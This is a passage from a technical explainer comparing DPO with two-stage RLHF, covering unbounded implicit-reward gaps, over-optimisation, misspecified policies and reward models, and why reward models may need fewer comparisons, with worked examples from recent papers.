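If judges prefer A to B 80% of the time and the data contain many labels for that pair, the loss is lowest when the implicit-reward gap is log 4, or about 1.39. But most datasets contain one label per pair, so the observed preference rate is 100%. The loss is then 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

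In DPO, β only converts log-ratios between the policy and the reference model into implicit rewards. If the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.39 between the preferred and rejected responses, their log-ratios must differ by 1.39 when β is 1 and by 13.9 when β is 0.1, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) shows that the KL penalty is overridden when the best gap is infinite. The log-ratio difference must then be infinite for every β, and the rejected response's probability goes to zero.

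Azar and colleagues showed this with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, in which A beat both others and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO's policy gave A almost every time, however large they made β. Their alternative, IPO, which trains toward a finite gap, stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

A reward model trained on the same labels also fits them best when the score gap is infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which underfits the labels and keeps its scores finite. The second stage then applies the KL penalty to fixed, finite scores, so the penalty can limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. If the score gap for a pair stops at 3, the best policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of the two responses' probabilities by e³, or about 20,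 when β is 1, and by e³⁰ when β is 0.1.

Stopping early can give DPO some of the same protection. If a DPO run stops when a pair's implicit-reward gap is 3, that pair's probability ratio changes by the same factor. The three-response experiment also exaggerates the danger, because each response has its own parameter. In a language model, millions of pairs share parameters, and conflicting labels on similar pairs limit how far any one gap can grow. The danger is greatest when a large model is trained for several passes over a small dataset.

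### Raised, but still less likely

Wills and colleagues measure DPO's success as the share of pairs in which training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the other. They prove that if the loss is within 0.005 of the lowest possible, this share is within 10 percentage points of the highest possible. But a pair can count towards the share even if the preferred response is still the less likely of the two.

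In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested how often models give the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the preference-trained models they examined did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. On one dataset, four 7-billion-parameter models, some trained with DPO and some with RLHF, scored 40–42%. They calculated that perfect optimisation would typically have given 93–99%. They also found that DPO rarely reversed the reference policy's ranking of a pair.

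These figures partly reflect length. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 100 extra tokens with an average probability of one half make it 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely. Preferred responses are often longer. After adjusting for length, Chen and colleagues found that the same four models scored 53–54%. They do not recommend the measure as a test of quality.

Even a perfectly trained policy may keep the rejected response ahead. Dividing the formula for π* for one response by the formula for the other gives

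π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) × (odds that judges prefer y_w)^(1/β)

If judges prefer y_w to the rejected response 73% of the time, the odds in its favor are about e. With a β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of y_w over the rejected response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the rejected response was a million times more likely than y_w under the reference policy, it is still about 45 times more likely under the best policy. This is the right trade-off under the KL penalty, for RLHF as well as for DPO.

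Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO's derivation depends on this not happening. Their assumption is that, for every pair in the data, the policy that is optimal for RLHF gives the preferred response the higher probability. This holds when

log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

They identify two failures when it does not hold. First, DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected response, because any improvement on the reference policy lowers the loss. Second, the gradient weakens before the policy makes both responses equally likely. By the time it does, the σ term in the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.20 for the pair with a million-to-one disadvantage, and to 0.009 for a log-probability disadvantage of 47.

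Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimum. The algebra above works whichever response the best policy favours, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. They therefore overstate their result when they conclude that the two methods optimise the same objective only if the assumption holds for all the data. Their proof that the methods diverge treats the pair's label as certain, which makes DPO's gap grow without limit whether or not the assumption holds. Their condition is better understood as a test of whether the shared optimum puts the preferred response first.

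They report that 45.5% of pairs failed this test for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The figure depends on the scale of the rewards. Their average reward gap was 0.02, or 0.20 after dividing by β. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would then prefer the better response only 50.5% of the time, which seems too low for pairs chosen to show a preference. A gap of 1 would add 10 to the log-probability difference, but the differences under the reference policy had a standard deviation of 46.7, so many pairs would probably still fail.

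Their proposed fix, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. In the loss, this becomes a margin that CPO subtracts from the implicit-reward gap:

margin = γ × ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) )

The constant γ sets the strength of the bonus, and setting it to zero gives ordinary DPO. The margin keeps the gradient strong for longer. As written, the margin would be enormous for a response of several hundred tokens, so a working version presumably rescales the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens.

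Yang and colleagues compared CPO and DPO on two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. On Arena-Hard, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted figures were 26.6% and 25.1%. The difference was much larger when they damaged the reference policy by training it on rejected responses. CPO then won 24–28% and DPO won 15–17%. DPO also left more pairs in which the preferred response had gained on the rejected one without overtaking it. These results suggest that DPO needs a reasonable reference policy, though they come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

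### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation was first a concern about separate reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and tracked the gold score. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid the problem.

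In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third direct loss called SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates first rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

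The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. IPO was also less prone than DPO and SLiC. A penalty on length did not remove the decline, so longer summaries were not the only cause. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reward-model training also described these win rates well:

quality = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data.

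The similar curves may have different causes, because DPO never scores a new response during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute DPO's curve to its loss, which they say constrains the policy too little. Under that loss, many policies fit the stored pairs equally well but differ in how much probability they give to responses outside the data.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked the probabilities during a DPO run and found a similar turning point. The preferred response's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout. The loss can keep improving after this point because the gap between them is still widening.

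The loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training. In the 2024 experiments, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy (the share of pairs it ordered correctly) correlated strongly with the win rate. Among policies of the same size, those with more accurate implicit rewards did not reliably write better summaries. To find when the win rate peaks, a developer has to generate responses at several points in training and have them judged.

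## Which approach does better when a model cannot express the right answer

Suppose every response has a true reward, judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a developer has unlimited comparisons. Two-stage RLHF and DPO can still produce different policies, because a network of a fixed size can represent only some functions. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work out how the better method depends on which network cannot represent the right answer. A reward model is capable if some setting of its parameters gives the true reward, and a policy is capable if some setting gives the best policy. A reward model or policy that is not capable is called limited, or misspecified.

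They judge a policy by its value, meaning its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model | Policy | Result with unlimited comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | Capable | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Capable | Limited | RLHF is at least as good, and online DPO may not catch up |
| Limited | Capable | DPO is at least as good |
| Limited | Limited in the same way | RLHF and DPO are equal, and online DPO can beat both |
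| Limited | Limited in a different way | Either can win |

### When both methods reach the same policy

If the reward model and the policy can both express the right answer, RLHF learns the true reward and finds the best policy for it. DPO reaches the same policy, as its derivation implies.

The methods can also agree when neither model can express the right answer. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards that the policy network can express, ignoring added constants. The reward model and DPO then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they find the same function. That function is the implicit reward of some policy the network can represent, and reinforcement learning on it recovers that policy.

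Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a similar result without a reference policy. They score a response by its log-probability, and in place of the KL penalty they use an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. Their theorem holds for any dataset, however small, provided both methods optimise exactly. With a reference policy, they must also assume that the policy class contains the optimum. Shi and colleagues avoid that assumption by matching the reward model to the policy's log-ratios instead of its log-probabilities.

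Real reward models and policies match only roughly, because a reward model outputs one number for a complete response, while a policy's score is a sum over tokens. Swamy and colleagues came close to a match by training both from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons. Online training with the reward model still beat offline DPO at summarisation, so something outside the theorem's assumptions must explain the difference.

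### A capable reward model and a limited policy

Shi and colleagues build most of their proofs on variations of one small example. A prompt has three possible responses: A and B have a true reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, and β is 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, between −2 and 2, which sets the three probabilities in the ratio

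A : B : C = e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1

Any change in θ that makes this policy more likely to give A relative to C makes it less likely to give B relative to C by the same factor. A restriction like this arises if the network's internal representation of C is exactly halfway between those of A and B. The best policy overall would split its probability between A and B and almost never give C, but no value of θ produces that policy.

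In two-stage RLHF, the reward model learns the rewards 12, 12 and 0. Reinforcement learning then searches for the θ with the highest value. Moving θ away from 0 in either direction makes C rarer, so θ ends at 2 or −2, which are equally good.

DPO instead has to fit the comparisons. Judges are split evenly between A and B, and almost always prefer either of them to C. At θ = 0, the policy's implicit rewards predict 50% for every pair. Moving θ to 2 has three effects on these predictions:

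- A beats C 88% of the time, which is closer to the truth.
- B beats C only 12% of the time, which is much further from it.
- A beats B 98% of the time, although the two are equally good.

The total loss over the three pairs rises from 2.08 to 4.27. DPO therefore keeps θ at 0 and returns the reference policy, the worst policy in the class.

| | Reference policy and DPO | Two-stage RLHF (θ = 2) | Best policy without the restriction |
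|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 33% | 87% | 50% |
| Probability of B | 33% | 2% | 50% |
| Probability of C | 33% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| Value | 8.0 | 9.9 | 11.6 |

The policy's limits affect the two methods at different stages. DPO fits the preference labels with the limited policy itself, so a wrong prediction about B against C counts in full even if the policy has almost stopped producing B. RLHF learns the rewards first, then trains the policy with each response weighted by how often the policy produces it. At θ = 2 the policy produces B less than 2% of the time, so its error on B has little effect in that second stage.

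With perfect reinforcement learning, RLHF can never do worse than DPO in this case, because its second stage finds the highest-value policy in the policy class. Real training only approximates this.

### Why fresh comparisons may not help

Online DPO compares responses from the current policy, so one might expect it to stop worrying about B. Shi and colleagues test this idea with the PILAF sampler, a method of choosing pairs from an earlier paper by Feng and colleagues. PILAF draws some pairs entirely from the current policy. For the other pairs, it draws one response from a version of the policy that exaggerates its departures from the reference policy, and one from a version closer to the reference policy. The mixture selects a pair of responses y and y′ with probability proportional to

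π(y|x) × π(y′|x) / ( p × (1 − p) )

Here p is the chance that y beats y′ according to the policy's implicit rewards. When the policy predicts a near-certain winner, p(1 − p) is small, so a given error in the reward gap has little effect on the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss. The division compensates by making PILAF select such pairs more often.

If the implicit-reward gaps are close to the true reward gaps, online DPO with PILAF moves the policy in nearly the same direction as RLHF with the true reward. The approximation gets worse as the true rewards become more spread out or the policy fits them less well.

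Both problems occur in the example, where the true gap between A and C is 12 but the policy can express a gap of at most 2. At θ = 2, the policy rarely produces B, but 44% of PILAF's comparisons are between A and B because their predicted gap is the widest. Judges have no preference between A and B, so these comparisons pull θ back towards 0. Like offline DPO, online DPO ends at the reference policy from any starting point. Drawing both responses from the current policy gives the same result here.

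### A limited reward model and a capable policy

The same example gives the opposite result if the restriction applies to the reward model. Suppose the reward model must score C halfway between A and B, while the policy can take any form. The reward model then has the same conflict that DPO had before, and its best fit gives all three responses the same score. Reinforcement learning on a constant score leaves the policy at the reference, with a value of 8.0. DPO has no such restriction and reaches the best policy, with a value of 11.6.

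Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is harder to represent than a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while the best policy has to choose each token according to the rewards of all the responses that could follow it, weighted by how likely the reference policy is to produce them. A network might therefore be large enough to serve as a reward model but too small to serve as a policy. Reward models are sometimes much smaller than policies, as InstructGPT's was, but by this argument the smaller model isn't necessarily the more limited one. The argument follows from the formula for the best policy, and doesn't establish how often real policies fall short.

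### When both models are limited

Shi and colleagues bound how much value each method can lose. For DPO, the loss is at most the largest error in any implicit-reward gap. For RLHF, it is at most the largest error in the reward model's gaps plus the largest error the policy makes in expressing those gaps. The sum of RLHF's two errors can be smaller than DPO's single error.

If the two model classes match, RLHF and offline DPO reach the same policy, and online DPO can do better. Shi and colleagues show this with an example in which A, B and C have true rewards of 24, 12 and 0, and the seesaw restriction applies to both models. RLHF and offline DPO stop at θ = 0.76, where the policy gives A 59% of the time and has a value of 15.6. Online DPO, with both responses drawn from the current policy, continues to θ = 2, where the policy gives A 87% of the time and has a value of 20.3.

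The extra movement comes from the choice of pairs. Offline training compares every pair equally often, and the comparisons of B with C keep θ low. As the online policy moves towards A, those comparisons become rare. At θ = 2 they make up less than 2% of the total, while comparisons of A with C, which raise θ, make up 87%.

Online DPO also has an advantage here because it receives new labels throughout training, whereas RLHF's reward model is trained only on comparisons between responses from the reference policy. RLHF would presumably gain much of the same benefit if the developer collected new comparisons and refitted the reward model.

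If the classes differ, which method does better can be a matter of chance. In one example, A and B have a true reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. DPO with the seesaw policy again stays at the reference, with a value of 0.67. The reward model can produce only one set of scores, which wrongly ranks B last. RLHF still reaches 0.73, because moving the seesaw in either direction raises the value.

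In another example, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF worse. The reward model can express everything the policy's implicit reward can, plus a function with twice the true reward gaps. That function fits the comparisons best, so reinforcement learning moves the policy too far from the reference policy. DPO does better, but only by about 0.000005 in value. These examples prove that either method can do better, but they don't establish how often each does or by how much.

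### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested the four combinations of capable and limited models with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They first trained it on 5,000 demonstrations from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They used an existing harmlessness reward model, also based on GPT-2-large, as the true reward, so they could measure results exactly instead of relying on judges.

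The experiments compared RLHF with online DPO, using three random seeds for each experiment. Models were limited by freezing layers, which prevents training from changing those layers' parameters. The limited policy had the first half of its layers frozen. The limited reward model could change only its last layer and the part that outputs the score. For a capable reward model, RLHF used the true reward directly.

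RLHF did better when the reward model was capable and the policy was limited. Online DPO did better when the reward model was limited, whether the policy was capable or limited. Shi and colleagues attribute online DPO's advantage when both were limited to a particularly weak reward model. They also multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 or 4 when both models were capable, and RLHF's advantage grew with the multiplier. This fits their analysis, in which online DPO's error increases as rewards become more spread out.

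The experiments test the theory less directly than these results suggest. Online DPO received exact preference probabilities, calculated from the true reward, for its own new responses. The limited reward model learned from a fixed set of responses, so some of online DPO's advantage may have come from better feedback. The comparison also leaves out offline DPO, the method most of the theorems apply to. For the RLHF runs, Shi and colleagues replaced PPO with a simpler loss that fits the policy's implicit-reward gaps to the reward model's gaps. They used ordinary sampling instead of PILAF, which they say is very similar at β = 0.1.

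Freezing half the layers of a small model is a severe restriction, so the result doesn't establish whether a current model with hundreds of times as many parameters is limited in the same way, or by enough to matter. Shi and colleagues cite studies of larger models that found the same pattern, including one in which RLHF beat DPO when the reward signal was perfect. But in such comparisons the methods usually also differ in whether the policy trained on fresh responses, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of capacity.

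### How the choice of pairs changes DPO's answer

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study limited policies in more detail. They prove that DPO finds the closest available match to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data, as Pukdee and colleagues found for preferences that no set of scores fits. The weights make no difference if the policy can express the true reward, but otherwise they determine which errors DPO makes.

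Gopalan and colleagues' example uses the same seesaw policy, with true rewards of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. If almost all the comparisons are between B and C, DPO raises B's probability to match judges' preference for B over C. The seesaw then lowers the probability of A, the best response. With β = 1 and unlimited labels, the results are:

| Method | Pairs in the data | Probability of A | Average true reward |
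|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | None | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | Almost all B against C | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO | Equal numbers of each pair | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO | Almost all A against B | 51% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage RLHF | Any mixture of the three | 66% | 2.42 |

In the worst case, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. Neither more labels nor a better optimiser would help, because the example already assumes unlimited labels and the exact minimum of the loss. RLHF's result here doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, because its reward model can fit all three pairs at once. DPO does harm in this example only when the data is very uneven, and with equal numbers of each pair it moves the policy in the right direction.

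The proposed repair, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that a limited policy cannot respond to every difference in reward. A small increase in θ from 0 makes A more likely and B less likely by the same amount, and leaves C almost unchanged. The first small step of reinforcement learning therefore depends only on the difference between A's reward and B's, so adding the same amount to both would not change that step.

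AuxDPO gives each response in the training data an extra number and fits the sum of the implicit reward and this number to the labels. The extra numbers are restricted to representing reward differences that would not affect the first step of RLHF. In the example, A and B must therefore have the same extra number. That number can fit the preferences for A and B over C, which leaves θ to fit the preference for A over B. AuxDPO then reaches θ = 0.5 and an average reward of 2.20, regardless of which pairs are most common.

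This removes the dependence on the data but still falls short of RLHF's 2.42. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO matches RLHF only when β is large enough to keep the policy very close to the reference policy, and β = 1 is too small here.

The version Gopalan and colleagues trained also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem assigns an extra number to every possible response, while the practical version has only two for each training pair. A large model has far more parameters than there are extra numbers, so usually the restriction holds exactly only if those numbers are all zero. For large models, they therefore test a looser method, which applies the restriction approximately to one batch at a time and prevents the numbers from all shrinking to zero.

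In one test, AuxDPO did better than DPO, IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO designed to stop preferred responses from losing probability. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO, 32.6% after DPOP and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When it was trained on some MMLU-Pro questions and tested on others, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

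AuxDPO also had a significant advantage over DPO when training was limited to the last layer or a small set of added parameters, as one would expect if AuxDPO corrects for limited capacity. These comparisons did not include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO recovers what RLHF would have achieved.

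## Why a reward model may need fewer comparisons than a policy

In two-stage RLHF, the comparisons reach the policy only through a reward model's scores. Scoring can lose information about the judges' preferences but cannot add any that was missing from the comparisons and the starting model, a rule known as the data processing inequality. Yet Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source results in which two-stage training beat purely offline training.

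Fresh responses do not add information either. The policy writes them and the reward model labels them, so no person makes a new judgement. With enough computing power, a developer could calculate the best policy for a given reward model without sampling any responses.

But the inequality limits only the information in the data, not how much a training method can learn from a given number of comparisons. Two-stage training can therefore outperform direct training if a reward model has less to learn than a policy.

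### When the reward has fewer parameters

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), Nika, Mandal and colleagues study rewards that are a weighted sum of d_R features of a response, and policies whose log-probabilities are, before normalisation, a weighted sum of d_P features. They bound how much average reward each method loses because it has only n comparisons. Leaving out constants and the loss that the KL penalty itself causes, Shi and colleagues summarise the bounds as follows:

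RLHF: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (β × n)

With 100 reward features, 1,000 policy features and β = 1, the bounds for 2,500 comparisons are 0.2 for RLHF and 0.4 for DPO. The two bounds are equal at 10,000 comparisons. At 40,000, DPO has the lower bound, 0.025 compared with 0.05 for RLHF.

The comparison also depends on β, because a small β raises DPO's bound and a large one limits how far the policy can move toward the highest-reward responses. If the developer balances the two effects, DPO's bound becomes roughly √(d_P / n), which falls at the same rate as RLHF's. The method with fewer parameters to learn then has the lower bound at every sample size. In the example, RLHF's bound is lower by a factor of about three.

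This explains the puzzle only if the reward has fewer parameters than the policy. Developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so the two have almost the same number of parameters. Nika and colleagues suggest that the difference may be larger for sequences of decisions, and writing a response token by token is such a sequence.

### What a policy has to learn

Unlike a reward model, a policy has to anticipate how each possible beginning is likely to continue. Shi and colleagues write the best policy's choice of the next token as

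π*(token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(token | text so far) × e^(q/β)

For the last token, q is the reward of the complete response. For any earlier token, q depends on what the reference policy would write next:

q = β × log( average of e^(q′/β) over the reference policy's next tokens )

Here q′ is the value of q after one more token.

For example, suppose a response consists of an opening, X or Y, and an ending. The reward is 2 for a good ending and 0 for a bad one, regardless of the opening. The reference policy writes a good ending 50% of the time after X but only 5% of the time after Y. With β = 1, q is 1.43 for X and 0.28 for Y, so the best policy's odds of X over Y are about 3.2 times the reference policy's.

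The reward model needs to learn only that good endings have a reward of 2. The policy also has to learn to prefer opening X, although the opening has no effect on the reward. If the reference policy were different, the reward would stay the same but the best policy would change.

This mixing can turn a simple reward into a complicated target. A sparse reward depends on only a few of the available features, but the reference policy may depend on all of them, in which case q does too.

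### A two-token task

Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO need more comparisons, even when both models can express the right answer and have the same number of parameters. In their task, a response has two tokens, a and b. A list of d numbers, ψ(a), describes the first token, and the reward is

r(a, b) = β × ( s·ψ(a) + c(a, b) ), where c(a, b) = ψ₁(b) + t·ψ(a)

The weights in s are sparse, with only k of the d nonzero. The weights in t are dense, so t·ψ(a) can depend on every feature of the first token. Both models receive c(a, b) as one of the features for the second token, and Shi and colleagues fix its weight at the true value in both, so the reward model has to learn only s.

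The policy cannot use c(a, b) in the same way. Once it has written a, the probabilities of all possible second tokens must sum to 1. The term t·ψ(a) is the same for every second token, so it cancels out. The policy has to account for that term when it chooses the first token, so it must learn s + t, a dense set of weights.

Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the reward gap between the two responses in each training pair. The last column below gives the rates for d = 1,000, k = 50 and n = 10 million, ignoring constants.

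| Method | Error rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model limited to k non-zero weights | k log d / n | 0.000035 |
| Reward model with a penalty on the size of its weights | √(k log d / n) | 0.0059 |
| DPO | d / n | 0.0001 |

In the first row, k log d is about 345, compared with 1,000 for DPO. DPO would therefore need about 2.9 times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

That advantage depends on a method that developers could not use at this size. Finding the best k weights exactly can require searching every set of k features, and there are more than 10⁸⁴ ways to choose 50 features from 1,000. The penalty in the second row is practical, but its guarantee is much weaker. With these numbers, the guarantee is better than DPO's rate only below about 2,900 comparisons, while the proof that no estimator can beat d / n for DPO requires more than a million comparisons. The penalty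 may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem does not show that it beats DPO.

A reward model benefits from the sparsity in this task only if its training favors sparse weights. The proof also covers only two-token responses, from an artificial dataset in which the second token always repeats the first. Shi and colleagues expect the same mechanism to operate in longer responses, where the formula for q still holds.

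The sparsity of real rewards has to be measured. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that a reward model with frozen features worked well using only 4.2–7.5% of its final weights, so k = 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, is a reasonable example.

They also trained GPT-2-large reward models and DPO policies, all starting from the same demonstration-trained model, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. They did this once with labels for which response was better and once with labels for which was safer. Every model ordered at least 85% of its training pairs correctly. With both kinds of label, the reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward grew as the number of comparisons fell.

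This result supports the claim that a reward takes fewer comparisons to learn than a policy. It provides little evidence on whether sparsity is the reason, because the training did not impose sparsity. The experiment also did not test whether the better reward model produced a better policy.

### The same comparisons, with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues compared the resulting policies. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, first on about 117,000 demonstrations and then on about 93,000 human comparisons. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries of 600 posts against human-written ones.

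They tried to keep the two procedures as similar as possible. They trained the offline policy on the human comparisons with the DPO loss. For the online policy, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same demonstration-trained model. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. They then trained the policy on these pairs with the same DPO loss and settings. This is a simplified form of online training, because the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training began.

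| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online, starting from the demonstration-trained model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same starting model and number of training steps, the online policy won by about 6 points at both model sizes. A round of online training also improved the finished DPO policy, by 9.6 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger. The reward model had therefore learned something from the comparisons that DPO either had not learned or had not turned into better summaries.

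In one version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also reduced the set of comparisons to smaller and smaller fractions, and the online policy's lead stayed at roughly 10–12 points. That lead is larger than the gaps in the table, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

In the same version, Swamy and colleagues check whether the online policy had only learned to produce responses that GPT-4o prefers. They calculated how well each policy fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Online training improved the offline DPO policy on this measure too.

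### Other explanations for the gap

A natural explanation is that a policy learns more from its own responses than from other models'. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on these new responses contain no new human judgements. The new responses therefore add no information, but they could still help the policy make better use of the information it has.

Another possibility is that offline training does not keep the policy close enough to the reference policy. The KL penalty applies to the policy's own responses, and a fixed dataset may not include enough of them. Swamy and colleagues cite experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap but did not close it. They also point to methods that do well without a reference policy, and to tasks where online training does better even though staying close to the reference policy matters little. Their argument that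 both of their own procedures used the same regulariser is weaker, because the same loss may control the policy less well when the responses are old.

Fresh pairs might also make the optimisation easier, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier to solve even if the original squares already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in the online training set. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

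The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, and reward models might be better than policies at learning from such varied data. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset, in which the demonstration-trained model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o chose between them. With this dataset, offline DPO won 56.8% of the time. Online training won 58.8% when it started from the demonstration-trained model and 65.2% when it started from the DPO policy.

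Swamy and colleagues emphasise the 65.2%, which shows that a reward model can still improve a DPO policy when the data are narrow. But the gap between the two policies that started from the same model fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. The responses in this dataset came from the offline policy's own starting model, so the smaller gap suggests that their source accounts for part of the original advantage.

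The last rival explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a summary: a reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and the plain log-probability from a policy trained without a reference policy. They measured the probability each assigned to the human choices in held-out comparisons. A model that always gave the two summaries equal chances would score 0.5.

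| Scoring method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Log-probability without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

These figures depend on each model's confidence as well as on whether it ranks the summaries correctly. The reward models were also trained with a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's. But Swamy and colleagues found the same order when they used each model's score to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries, a test that depends only on ranking. This suggests that the reward models did generalise better. Swamy and colleagues regard this explanation as incomplete, however, because the reward models were already better on familiar kinds of response, which also needs explaining.

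### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Their explanation is that recognising a good response is often simpler than producing one. Computer scientists call this a generation-verification gap. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, but solving one can be hard.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. A reward model needs some examples in which a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall beats one that doesn't, so that it can learn what counts as a good route. Learning the best policy directly requires comparisons that establish which way to turn at every point in the maze.

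The number of examples a method needs depends, by a standard statistical argument, on how many functions it has to choose between. If the reward model and the policy can express equally many functions, a simpler target does not automatically need less data. Swamy and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, citing several lines of research, that neural networks tend to find simple functions first, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones.

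Under these assumptions, training the reward model quickly produces a simple reward that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches for the best policy for that reward. The procedure can therefore only produce policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would reach the same result if a developer could restrict it to that set, provided the policy network can represent those policies. They know of no practical way to do this other than training a simple reward model first.

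DPO still faces the harder problem even though it treats the policy as a reward model, because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and at each token the network has to represent something like the q in Shi and colleagues' formula. The two explanations are therefore closely related. Shi and colleagues describe one kind of simplicity, sparsity, which can disappear when the reward becomes a policy, while Swamy and colleagues make a broader claim about complexity.

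Swamy and colleagues offer evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose the best of several summaries. All three worked about equally well, whether the policy that wrote the summaries had 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters, but the larger policy wrote better summaries. These results fit the hypothesis, but reward models might also stop improving with size because the comparisons are too few or too noisy.

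### Two predictions

If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of online training should disappear on tasks where writing a response is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks, using the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment made writing easier by asking for summaries of only two words. When a response is a single token, a model can convert rewards directly into the best policy because there is no later text to plan for. Two-word summaries come close to this case. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries and chose between them. The demonstration-trained model won 6.3% of its comparisons. Offline DPO raised the win rate to 21.9%, and a further round of online training raised it to 23.2%. Online training thus added 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for full-length summaries.

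The second experiment made judging harder by replacing the human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. The models never saw the reference summaries for the test posts. To predict this score perfectly, a reward model would have to know the hidden text, and a policy with the same knowledge could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online training scored 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so the first pass had not reached the highest possible score.

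Both results match the prediction, but they could also have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset can cover a larger share of them, which would also reduce the benefit of fresh responses. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to improve any policy. The hypothesis implies this for a complicated reward, but any account in which online training needs an accurate reward model would predict the same result.

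### What would count against the hypothesis

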